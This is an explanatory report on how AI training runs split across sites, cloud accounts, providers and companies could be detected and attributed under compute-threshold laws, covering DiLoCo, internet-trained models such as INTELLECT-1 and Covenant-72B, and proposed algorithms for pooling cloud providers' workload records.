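# Detecting and attributing AI training runs split across sites, accounts, cloud providers and companies

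## How a training run can be split, and what it means to detect and attribute one

A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model. Developers normally train large models in one data centre, on thousands of closely connected chips. Such a data centre is hard to overlook, and its owner can be identified. Newer methods, called low-communication training, let the chips work far apart and exchange little data. One run can then be spread across several sites, customer accounts, cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power) or companies. Such a run is a *split run*, and each group of chips that computes one part of it is a *worker*.

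Laws in Europe and California attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so governments have reason to care where large runs take place and whose they are. Detecting a split run means establishing from outside evidence that training is under way and that scattered workers are part of it. Attributing the run means establishing who controls it and who is legally responsible for it.

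### How much computation training takes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Before training, its predictions are useless. To train it, chips run the model on a batch of text to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), measure the error, and calculate the direction in which to adjust each parameter to reduce that error. The list of these directions is called the gradient. The chips then adjust all the parameters slightly in those directions and move on to the next batch. A big run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

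The cost is easy to estimate. For transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, put it at about 6N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. A third of that goes on the prediction and the rest on the gradient. Over D tokens of training text the total is therefore

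C = 6ND.

C is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI gives this figure in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) for one of the largest models that volunteers and start-ups had by then trained over the internet.

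Lawmakers have set compute thresholds well above that. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation passes 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and later fine-tuning counts towards it, as the law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The 10-billion-parameter model would need about 170 times as much computation to reach even the EU threshold.

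Both laws count the total compute used to train a model, regardless of where the chips were. Splitting a run across five sites does not change the legal duty, but it may mean that no one outside the developer can add up the total.

### Why large runs are usually easy to see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of AI data centres rates Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used for comparison, at just under 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Real runs achieve less, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 30% of the rated speed. At 30%, a single chip would need more than 500 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 2,000 chips, or about 20,000 to reach the Californian threshold. The largest run Epoch AI knew of when it wrote, for xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take close to 100,000 chips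 over the same 100 days.

In conventional training, each chip does a share of the work and exchanges results with the others after every step. No chip can start the next step until the exchange is over. The usual arrangement, as *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes it, is therefore several thousand devices, all powered up in the same physical location and connected by high-bandwidth cables.

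A building like that is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the largest site it tracks, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The equipment gives off so much heat that cooling units cover the roofs and surrounding ground, where satellites photograph them. From the number and size of the fans, Epoch AI can estimate a site's power, usually to within a factor of 1.4. It also looks for rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, then searches for the permits that local authorities require for the generators' exhaust.

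Ownership is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

This kind of watching has limits even for unsplit runs. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a wide uncertainty range of 30% to 79%, and sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A run just above the European threshold fits easily in one. A building's owner is also often not its user. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use, and the terms for any given site are often secret. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites therefore lists owners and users separately. For Colossus 1, it lists SpaceXAI as owner and Anthropic as user.

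### Data parallelism

The simplest way to split a run is to divide its data. Each worker holds a complete copy of the model and trains on a different portion of the text. After every batch, the workers pool and average their gradients, then all make the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. This method is called *data parallelism*, and the pooling is called *synchronisation*.

A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so each exchange of gradients is about as large as the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to process. Over a fast connection inside a data centre, synchronisation might add 1 second, so the chips would be working 80% of the time. Over the public internet, it might add 60 seconds, and they would be working only 6.25% of the time. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek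 v3, a model of 671 billion parameters, in this way over ordinary home connections would take 5,000 years.

A developer with enough money can deal with the problem by buying better cable, while those who can't afford it need a training method that exchanges less data. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA has tested splitting the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

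### DiLoCo, step by step

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training) is the best known of these methods. It came out of Google DeepMind in 2023 and is still a form of data parallelism, but the workers synchronise rarely. One round goes like this:

1. All k workers start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each worker trains on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. Worker i ends up with its own version of the model, θᵢ.
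3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference, θ − θᵢ.
4. The differences are combined into an average, Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
5. A second optimiser treats Δ as though it were a gradient and uses it to adjust the shared parameters θ. This is the outer update. Every worker receives the result, and the next round begins.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers train it to 0.90 and 0.96, they send the decreases, 0.10 and 0.04. The simplest outer update subtracts the average, 0.07, which moves the shared value to 0.93, halfway between the workers' values. Douillard and colleagues found that this update performed poorly and got better results with one that has momentum, meaning it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

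The reduction in communication comes entirely from step 2. Each message is roughly as big as before, but the workers send H times fewer of them. In the main experiment, eight workers trained for 64,000 steps and synchronised every 500, so they exchanged updates 128 times. In the timetable of Kryś and colleagues, the same interval means one exchange about every 33 minutes. For chips connected over the internet, this raises the share of time spent on useful work from 6.25% to over 97%.

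In that experiment, DiLoCo did not reduce the model's quality. Its perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Lower is better. A run with eight times as many updates scored 14.72 but took eight times as long. However, these models were very small, with at most 400 million parameters, and the main run began from a model that had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training.

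Later assessments differ in emphasis. Epoch AI stresses that the method loses efficiency as workers are added. Going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 workers suggests a run would need six times the FLOP for the same result. Kryś and colleagues cite the same 2025 scaling study for its finding that the method works better as models grow. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the method is best suited to training large models on a modest number of big workers.

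Low-communication training reduces the traffic between workers but not the computation. The chips still have to be housed somewhere, run for weeks and use electricity, and the workers still have to exchange updates occasionally.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Who is in charge of a split run matters as much as where its workers are. Kryś and colleagues argue that policy discussions conflate two situations, and they propose a term for each. In *distributed training*, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In *decentralised training*, many parties contribute machines with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model trained on chips on several continents.

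Other writers use these terms more loosely. Epoch AI's article on power has "decentralized" in its title but is about a single company's data centres, so its subject is distributed training in this vocabulary.

A distributed run has a central controller to which investigators can attribute it, even if the evidence is scattered, but a decentralised run may have no single controller. This problem is still partly hypothetical because, according to Kryś and colleagues, no training system had become fully decentralised as of 2025. Some organisation usually ran the server that passed updates between machines, or assigned the machines work and kept track of them, and a regulator can contact that organisation.

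### Ordinary reasons for splitting a run

Most split runs are lawful, and developers split them for ordinary reasons. The first is electricity. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030, several times what the biggest site can draw today. Utilities hesitate to promise that much power to one customer in one place, and in the United States a request to connect even 200 megawatts to the grid can take more than four and a half years.

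Smaller amounts of power are easier to find, because grids are built for peaks that seldom occur. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would delay a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI still thinks companies would prefer one big campus if they could get enough power for it.

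Developers may also split a run to save resources. Low-communication methods can use idle chips and older hardware, and different workers can run on different types of chip. These methods can also leave data where it is, which suits owners of private records who would never hand them over to an AI company.

Distributed training threatens the physical detectability of frontier runs only if they move to large numbers of small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate chips, says this detectability could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. But every site in Epoch AI's 23-site sketch would be at least three times the size below which data centres become hard to find, so an observer would see all 23, though not that they were working on one model. Epoch AI also doubts that the networks now trying to train across many small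 sites will assemble enough chips before 2030.

The survey also reports a more radical objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computation is ["just distributed computing"](#) and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing. That would be a strong argument against supervising every use of AI chips, but a weaker one against the narrower aim of finding the few runs that exceed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

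### Compute structuring

Some developers might split a run in order to escape a rule. *Compute structuring* means dividing or altering computing work so as to avoid a rule that depends on its size or type. The name comes from banking, where structuring is the practice of breaking a large transaction into small ones that no bank has to report. Seferis and Fist distinguish three forms:

- **Sequential:** the developer cuts the run into successive jobs, each of which takes over the half-trained model from the one before.
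- **Parallel:** the jobs run at the same time under different accounts or providers, as workers in one data-parallel run. (Seferis and Fist call this form "disaggregated".)
- **Masked:** the developer makes training look like some other kind of computing.

Low-communication training matters mainly for the parallel form. Sequential structuring needs no new technology, and Seferis and Fist consider it the most straightforward of the three forms. Each form calls for different evidence. An investigator needs records that go back over time to piece together a sequence of jobs, and records from several places at the same moment to recognise parallel ones. Detecting masking requires *workload classification*, which means deciding from external signs whether chips are training a model, running a finished one or doing something else.

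Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible if cloud providers pool their records. Kryś and colleagues are more worried because no such pooling exists, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt structuring, which means splitting a run to avoid detection. Structuring is also hard to identify because a company may split a parallel run simply because it lacks enough electricity, and the two cases can look identical from outside.

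### Four questions

"Detecting a split run" covers four separate questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for the next.

Workload classification tries to determine whether training is happening at a site. A large data center may be used to answer chatbot queries, or to run a hundred different jobs for a hundred customers.

*Are these workers part of one run?* Two sites may both be training, but on different models. Evidence that they are part of the same run is called *linkage*, and without it nobody can tell whether a run has crossed a threshold.

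Factual attribution means identifying who controls the run. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a provider to verify who its customers are, help with this as long as they require the provider to identify the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the account.

Legal attribution means determining who is legally responsible for a training run. This depends on how a statute defines a developer or provider, as well as on the facts.

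In an invented example, a company called Alder trains one model with four workers, each using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold, but each worker alone is well below it.

Alder rents the first two workers from one cloud provider, in Ireland and in Ohio, because neither region has enough free chips for both. Splitting the run between *regions* hides whether large-scale training is happening at all, since anyone studying the buildings sees two medium-sized data centres with many tenants. The provider can tell more easily, because it bills both workers to the same customer.

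The third worker is with the same provider, but on an account that a contractor opened. The *account* boundary hides who controls the worker. Even if the provider's engineers notice that three workers are exchanging updates, the customer file for the third names the contractor.

Alder goes to a cheaper rival for the fourth worker. Now the *provider* boundary hides that the workers are one run. Each provider may be able to recognise training on its own machines, but neither has the records of all four workers, so neither can work out the total.

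Finally, a subsidiary in another country takes ownership of the finished model and releases it. An investigator with access to every log and contract could now describe exactly what happened, but would still have to work out which *legal entity* is legally accountable, the parent that directed the training or the subsidiary that put the model on the market. Nothing Alder has done so far is unlawful. It bought capacity where it was available, and whether it breaks the law depends on what the responsible company now reports.

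## Models trained openly over the internet

Several groups have publicly trained language models on scattered machines and published detailed accounts of how they did it. The two most informative decentralised runs are INTELLECT-1 (2024) and Covenant-72B (2026). They give the clearest picture available of a split run, but they were easier to detect than most would be because their organisers wanted people to watch.

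### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds software for decentralised training, trained INTELLECT-1 for 42 days in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which was used in the earlier worked example. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty companies and individuals lent the machines. The run began with four servers and grew to 14, each with eight H100 chips, so at most 112 chips were working at once. The servers were in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia.

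The workers used DiLoCo and trained separately for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges. The team also shortened each number in an update from 32 bits to 8. Together, these changes reduced traffic 400-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

Distance still slowed training. With all the servers in the United States, a typical exchange took 103 seconds and the chips spent almost 96% of their time computing. With servers across three continents, a typical exchange took 469 seconds and the chips spent 83% of their time computing. Servers could join or leave during the run without stopping it for long, but when four of 12 disappeared at once, the team resumed from a saved copy of the model.

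INTELLECT-1 was weak even for its time. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. Meta's LLaMA-7B, which had trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B, which is slightly larger than INTELLECT-1, scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 trailed both on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage. The models also differ in data and design, so splitting the run may not be the cause of INTELLECT-1's weak performance.

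### Covenant-72B

The next big step came from the company Covenant AI and researchers at Mila, a Canadian institute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters trained on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper doesn't give the total computation, but by the 6ND formula it is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times that of INTELLECT-1.

Prime Intellect had approved its contributors in advance, but anyone could join Covenant's run if they supplied a server with at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. On average, about 24 were sending updates at a time, and the system merged the best updates, up to 20 per round.

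When anyone can join a training run, a participant might collect the reward without doing any work, or submit a copy of someone else's update. Covenant AI used a program called a validator to check for this. The system assigns each participant a portion of the training text. The validator then applies the participant's update to the model and measures how much the model's predictions improve on that portion and on random text. If they improve more on the random text, the participant probably did not do the assigned work and receives a negative score. To save time, the validator tests only a sample of participants and keeps a running ranking.

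Covenant AI also made each update more than 146 times smaller than a full one. Each participant sent only the largest changes, about one in every 64, in heavily rounded form, and saved the rest to add to later updates. A round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size trained across continents, was 83%.

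Covenant-72B is roughly as good as older conventionally trained models of its size, but not as good as recent ones. It scored 67.1% on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%, and the 65-billion-parameter LLM360 K2 scored 65.5%. Both models beat Covenant-72B on HellaSwag. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B followed instructions better than the chat versions of the other two, but it scored 63.9% on a test of school arithmetic problems, compared with K2's 79.0%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make these comparisons imperfect.

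Their tests also show that a large training run does not necessarily produce a capable model. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

### Pluralis and Google

In both of these runs, every worker held a complete copy of the model. The start-up Pluralis instead divides the model into stages of several layers each and gives each device one stage. Each device runs its stage and passes the result to another device that holds the next one. This lets a home graphics card help train a model far too big for its memory.

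*Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. In an earlier public run, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world. This kind of run would look different to a detector than Covenant's, because the devices have to pass results along continually, while Covenant's participants exchanged updates about every 20 minutes. A contributor can also take part without having the whole model.

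Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is a distributed training method in which a central program, the synchroniser, merges whichever updates have arrived and continues without waiting for the rest. In ordinary DiLoCo, workers wait for the slowest among them at every exchange. A worker that fails under the decoupled method can rejoin later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested the method by simulating the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer. With eight workers, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could shrink to exclude broken machines. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with the method performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

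*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google also trained with this method, across four US regions connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can roughly supply that bandwidth, so the run needed no purpose-built cable. The workers no longer have to follow a shared schedule, so a check that looks for sites pausing in unison would be less reliable. However, every worker still has to contact the synchroniser.

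### What an outsider could have seen

Anyone could follow INTELLECT-1 as it happened on Prime Intellect's public dashboard. The technical report maps the contributors' locations and thanks 26 of them by name. Only about five of the names are recognisable organisations, such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, and most of the others are online handles. Eight of the handles reappear in the acknowledgements of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a later Prime Intellect run, so an outsider could tell that the same contributors had supplied machines to both runs without learning who they were.

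The run also left traces that the public could not see. All the servers joined a single private network through the commercial service Tailscale, and each sent a signal every two seconds to a central store that tracked which machines were active. Anyone with access to that store would have had a minute-by-minute list of the machines in the run. It is hard to imagine better evidence that the machines belonged to the same run. Prime Intellect's software needed this record to work, so it would have existed even if the run had been private.

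Covenant's run left a more permanent record. Participants registered on Bittensor, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that anyone can read. Lidin and colleagues counted participants from the IDs on this ledger, and an outsider could have done the same. They call their count of 70 a minimum because an ID can change owners, but it could also be too high if some operators held several IDs. The ledger is much better evidence that an ID took part in the run than of who was behind it. The rewards may help identify participants, since a payment can lead to a person once it reaches a business that checks its customers' identities.

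Each participant uploaded its updates to a storage account with Cloudflare, a cloud company, and the others downloaded them from there. Even if the chips were with dozens of different hosts, all the participants used the same storage company, so an investigator with legal power over Cloudflare could presumably have obtained account details for the whole run in one request.

Covenant's validator came closest to establishing linkage directly. A good score means an update improved this model, and improved it most on the text assigned to that participant. That is hard to do without training the model. But the test requires the current model and the update, and an outsider to a private run would have neither.

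Factual attribution was easier than the word "decentralised" suggests, because Covenant's team made the main decisions about the run. It chose the model's design and training data, extended the training schedule when fewer participants joined than planned, and reduced the size of the outer updates when progress stalled late in the run. The people who contributed chips, who could in principle have numbered in the thousands, had no say in these decisions.

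Much of this evidence exists because the organisers wanted publicity. A private run would have no dashboard, map, list of acknowledgements, published model or technical report. Without a report, its compute would be harder to estimate, because the FLOP totals given here rest on parameter and token counts that only the developers could supply. If someone knew only that INTELLECT-1 had used up to 112 H100s for 42 days, Epoch AI's usual assumptions about chip speed would have led them to an estimate of about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is four times the real figure, partly because the run had fewer servers for much of the time. Near a compute threshold, an error of that size could decide whether a run seems to fall under the law.

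The companies that house a private run's chips or carry its updates could still see part of it, but the general public probably could not. At its peak, INTELLECT-1 used 14 servers in eight data centres, which no satellite would pick out. Google's 12-billion-parameter run is perhaps the closest example here to a private run, and outsiders know only what Google chose to publish about it.

Coordination is also becoming less centralised. In Pluralis' 8-billion-parameter run, intermediate results passed through central machines. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, devices in a September 2026 test sent these results directly to one another. The devices still used a shared store for coordination.

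### How far behind the frontier

All of these runs are small next to those of the leading companies.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Multiple of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.006 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.003 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.05 |
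| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | not public | not public | 5 × 10^26 | 50 |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, which is no longer a new model. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the computation used in frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 5,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

People disagree about whether the gap will close. Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If decentralised and centralised runs both kept growing at their existing rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that pooled AI training could one day exceed any single facility, noting that Bitcoin's network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years because it paid people to take part.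 Bitcoin shows that payment can assemble a great deal of hardware, but its machines hardly need to communicate, while in low-communication training each extra worker tends to add less.

Epoch AI thinks the techniques would probably work at frontier scale, but doubts that these networks will gather enough chips before 2030. At its peak, the protein simulator Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Hardware worth about $30 billion, as much as Bitcoin's, could perform 3 × 10^27. From comparisons like these, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks have room to grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough to sustain the current pace of growth for three to six years.

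Covenant-72B was still in training when Epoch AI published that forecast, so the finished run offers a rough check on it. INTELLECT-1 ended in November 2024 and the Covenant report appeared in March 2026. An eightfold increase over those 16 months is a little under fivefold a year, about the same as the frontier's rate. Two runs by different organisations are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no sign that the gap is closing.

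For regulation, comparing internet training runs with the frontier may be the wrong test, because the legal compute thresholds are fixed. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the EU threshold. If the compute used in internet runs grows 20-fold a year, a run would reach that threshold in about spring 2027 and California's at the end of 2027. At fivefold growth, the dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029. These dates are extrapolations, and Pluralis's 2026 runs were much smaller than Covenant's. Still, a project the size of Folding@home at its peak would already be enough to cross the EU threshold. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralised projects limit the reach of regulation if enforcement depends on monitoring large data centres.

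Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, compute governance researchers interviewed by Transformer, think the fears are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for frontier training, even when several sites are combined. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud providers also know who their large customers are, and could share that information to detect anyone dividing a run among them. The industry's plans are consistent with this view. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes Google, Cisco and Marvell developing networks to connect distant sites, and the customers for such equipment are the companies that Heim and Pilz would watch.

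That argument is convincing for frontier runs but less so for runs just above a threshold. By the estimate given earlier, 2,000 H100s could reach the European threshold in 100 days, and far more than a dozen companies can buy or rent that many. Transformer's article also argues that even if each site were small enough to escape notice, connecting them would require huge amounts of fibre and easily spotted construction work. Google's four-region run weakens this point because, although the model was small by Google's standards, it trained over connections of a kind that data centres already have.

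The AI researcher Ege Erdil raises a different doubt in the same article. After a model has learned to predict text, developers increasingly improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because it needs fewer exchanges between chips, although Erdil stresses how little anyone yet knows about where it will lead. Prime Intellect has already tried this with INTELLECT-2, using attempts gathered from more than 800 contributed machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that producing the attempts took four times as much computation as the training machines used. Most of the computation therefore went into generating text with the model, which is also what chips do when they answer a chatbot's users.

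## Combining workload records from several cloud providers

If cloud providers pooled their records of who used their chips and for how long, a regulator could add up the parts of a split run. Seferis and Fist propose two short algorithms based on this idea, which they think would probably catch a developer who splits a run to stay below a compute threshold. Their argument is theoretical. It relies on five assumptions about the cloud industry, and they have not tested the algorithms on a provider's records.

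### What providers already record

The design builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to watch for money laundering. One role it proposes for providers is keeping high-level records of each customer's chip use. After an incident, investigators could use these records to trace a model back to the people who trained it. Tim Fist is an author of both papers, so the later one is not an independent check on the earlier.

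These records are better evidence of how much computing an account did than of whose account it was. Every provider keeps billing records of the type and number of chips a customer rented and the hours they ran, and customers can hardly alter them. Providers also log power use and traffic between machines, and some log how busy each chip is. A customer could distort these readings, but doing so would probably reduce performance. Providers hold names, addresses and payment details as well, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this.

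A provider can convert the chip-hours on a bill into FLOP by multiplying them by the speed of the chips. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an H100 performs about 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a bill for 1.9 million H100-hours corresponds to roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends defining thresholds in total operations partly because this conversion is easy.

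Estimates of how many chips a run needs differ, however. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed. Epoch AI's assumptions give about 22,000 for the same period. Both use similar percentages of rated speed, so most of the gap must come from different assumptions about the rated speed itself. Providers that pool their records would need to agree on one conversion from chip time to operations, or the same run could fall on either side of a threshold depending on who did the calculation.

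The result is also only an upper bound on the compute used in any one training run. A customer may have left chips idle or used them for 20 small models, and a bill doesn't show whether that happened or the customer trained one large model.

### The five assumptions

Seferis and Fist assume the following:

1. **Few providers.** Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
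2. **Recorded metrics.** Providers can record the key measurements for each workload (a computing job that a customer runs) without reading the customer's code or data.
3. **Known customers.** Providers run a KYC scheme, so they know which customer is behind which workload.
4. **Shared reports.** Providers report large workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body, using identifiers in place of legal names if privacy requires it.
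5. **Limited time.** A developer wants the finished model within about 18 months. A typical run takes around 100 days.

The second assumption is the best supported. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and learned that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services. The third and fourth are proposals more than descriptions of current practice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that cloud providers in the United States have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing is only partly in place and expect the main obstacle to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure.

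Under the fifth assumption, Seferis and Fist count the scheme as effective if it forces an evader to spend three years or more on a hidden run, because by then the model will be out of date. That standard is sensible for someone worried about dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't match the law. The European and Californian thresholds count total computation, so a developer who spent four years on a run would still have the same legal duties at the end.

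### Algorithm 1: labelling a workload

The first algorithm gives each workload one of three labels.

1. The customer declares what the workload is for. If the answer is training, the label is "training" and the procedure ends.
2. Otherwise, the provider works out the workload's total computation in FLOP, its speed in FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between its machines.
3. The provider compares each figure with a limit. A workload that reaches all three limits gets the label "training". One that reaches some of them is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training".

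Customers gain nothing by declaring that they are running a chatbot, because the provider applies the same three tests either way.

The limit for total computation is far below the legal threshold because it is meant to catch parts of a run. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. They took the 10^26 figure from a US executive order, which was revoked in January 2025 according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but California's law now uses the same number.

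They intend the labels to be cautious, because a false alarm leads only to an inspection, while a missed run could do much more harm. They also argue that a developer who disguises training can only add activity to it, so the computation, speed and bandwidth can never fall below what the training needs. This argument is convincing for computation but weaker for bandwidth, because low-communication training needs less of it. However, the algorithm doesn't depend on bandwidth, since a workload that reaches the computation or speed limit still counts as potentially training.

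*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the whole defence depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips, and fails if customers can disguise the work. This objection applies only partly to Algorithm 1, which selects workloads by size and so will flag a very large training run even if it is disguised. But the algorithm would give the same label to a popular chatbot, which is also a very large workload, and an inspector would still have to work out which of the two was training.

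### Algorithm 2: adding workloads together

The second algorithm takes one customer at a time. It gathers the customer's workloads that might be training and, for every possible period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest, adds up three kinds of group:

- workloads that ran one after another;
- workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D;
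- combinations of the two.

Each group then undergoes two tests. The customer is labelled "to be inspected" if the group's total computation reaches the legal threshold or its speed reaches a limit called R. Customers whose workloads pass every test are labelled "benign".

The test of speed lets a regulator act early, because a developer may be using chips fast enough to cross the threshold in two months even though its total so far is small. Seferis and Fist would set R so low that anyone below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model.

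The algorithm's input is a list of workloads that are running or booked. A developer who books each job after the last one ends would never have more than one on the list, so a working version would have to include finished jobs too. Providers would need a rule on how long to keep records of finished jobs, and the fifth assumption implies a minimum of 18 months.

### An example with three providers

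Suppose a company called Birch trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. Birch divides the work equally among three cloud providers and finishes in 100 days. Each provider hosts a workload of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which needs about 780 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed, the figure Epoch AI usually assumes. Birch does not declare any of this work as training.

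Algorithm 1 flags all three workloads. Scaling Seferis and Fist's suggestion down to the European threshold gives a first limit of 10^23 FLOP, and each workload is 40 times larger. But each provider, looking only at its own records, would still conclude that Birch was well below 10^25 FLOP.

The central body then runs Algorithm 2 on the pooled reports. The workloads overlap in time, so it has to check whether they exchanged data. If they exchanged more than D, it adds them up, gets 1.2 × 10^25 and marks Birch for inspection.

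Now suppose one provider doesn't report. The visible total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so only the speed test can mark Birch for inspection. Spreading 10^25 FLOP over three years gives an R of about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The two visible workloads together run at more than eight times that speed, so Birch is still marked. If the regulator had based R on a typical run of 100 days, Birch would not have been marked.

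| Test | All three report | One is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25, caught | 8 × 10^24, missed |
| Speed, R based on three years (1.1 × 10^17 per second) | 1.4 × 10^18, caught | 9.3 × 10^17, caught |
| Speed, R based on 100 days (1.2 × 10^18 per second) | 1.4 × 10^18, caught | 9.3 × 10^17, missed |

The low value of R causes false alarms. At Epoch AI's assumed speed, about 180 H100s are enough to reach it, not many more than the 112 that contributors lent to INTELLECT-1 at its peak. The test also measures only speed, so a customer who rented 180 chips for a single day would reach R. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect to deal with only a handful of companies rich enough to train frontier models. For a threshold of 10^26, where the same calculation gives about 1,800 chips, the false alarms may be tolerable. At the European threshold, inspectors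 would have to investigate many start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses, and a flag on Birch would not stand out.

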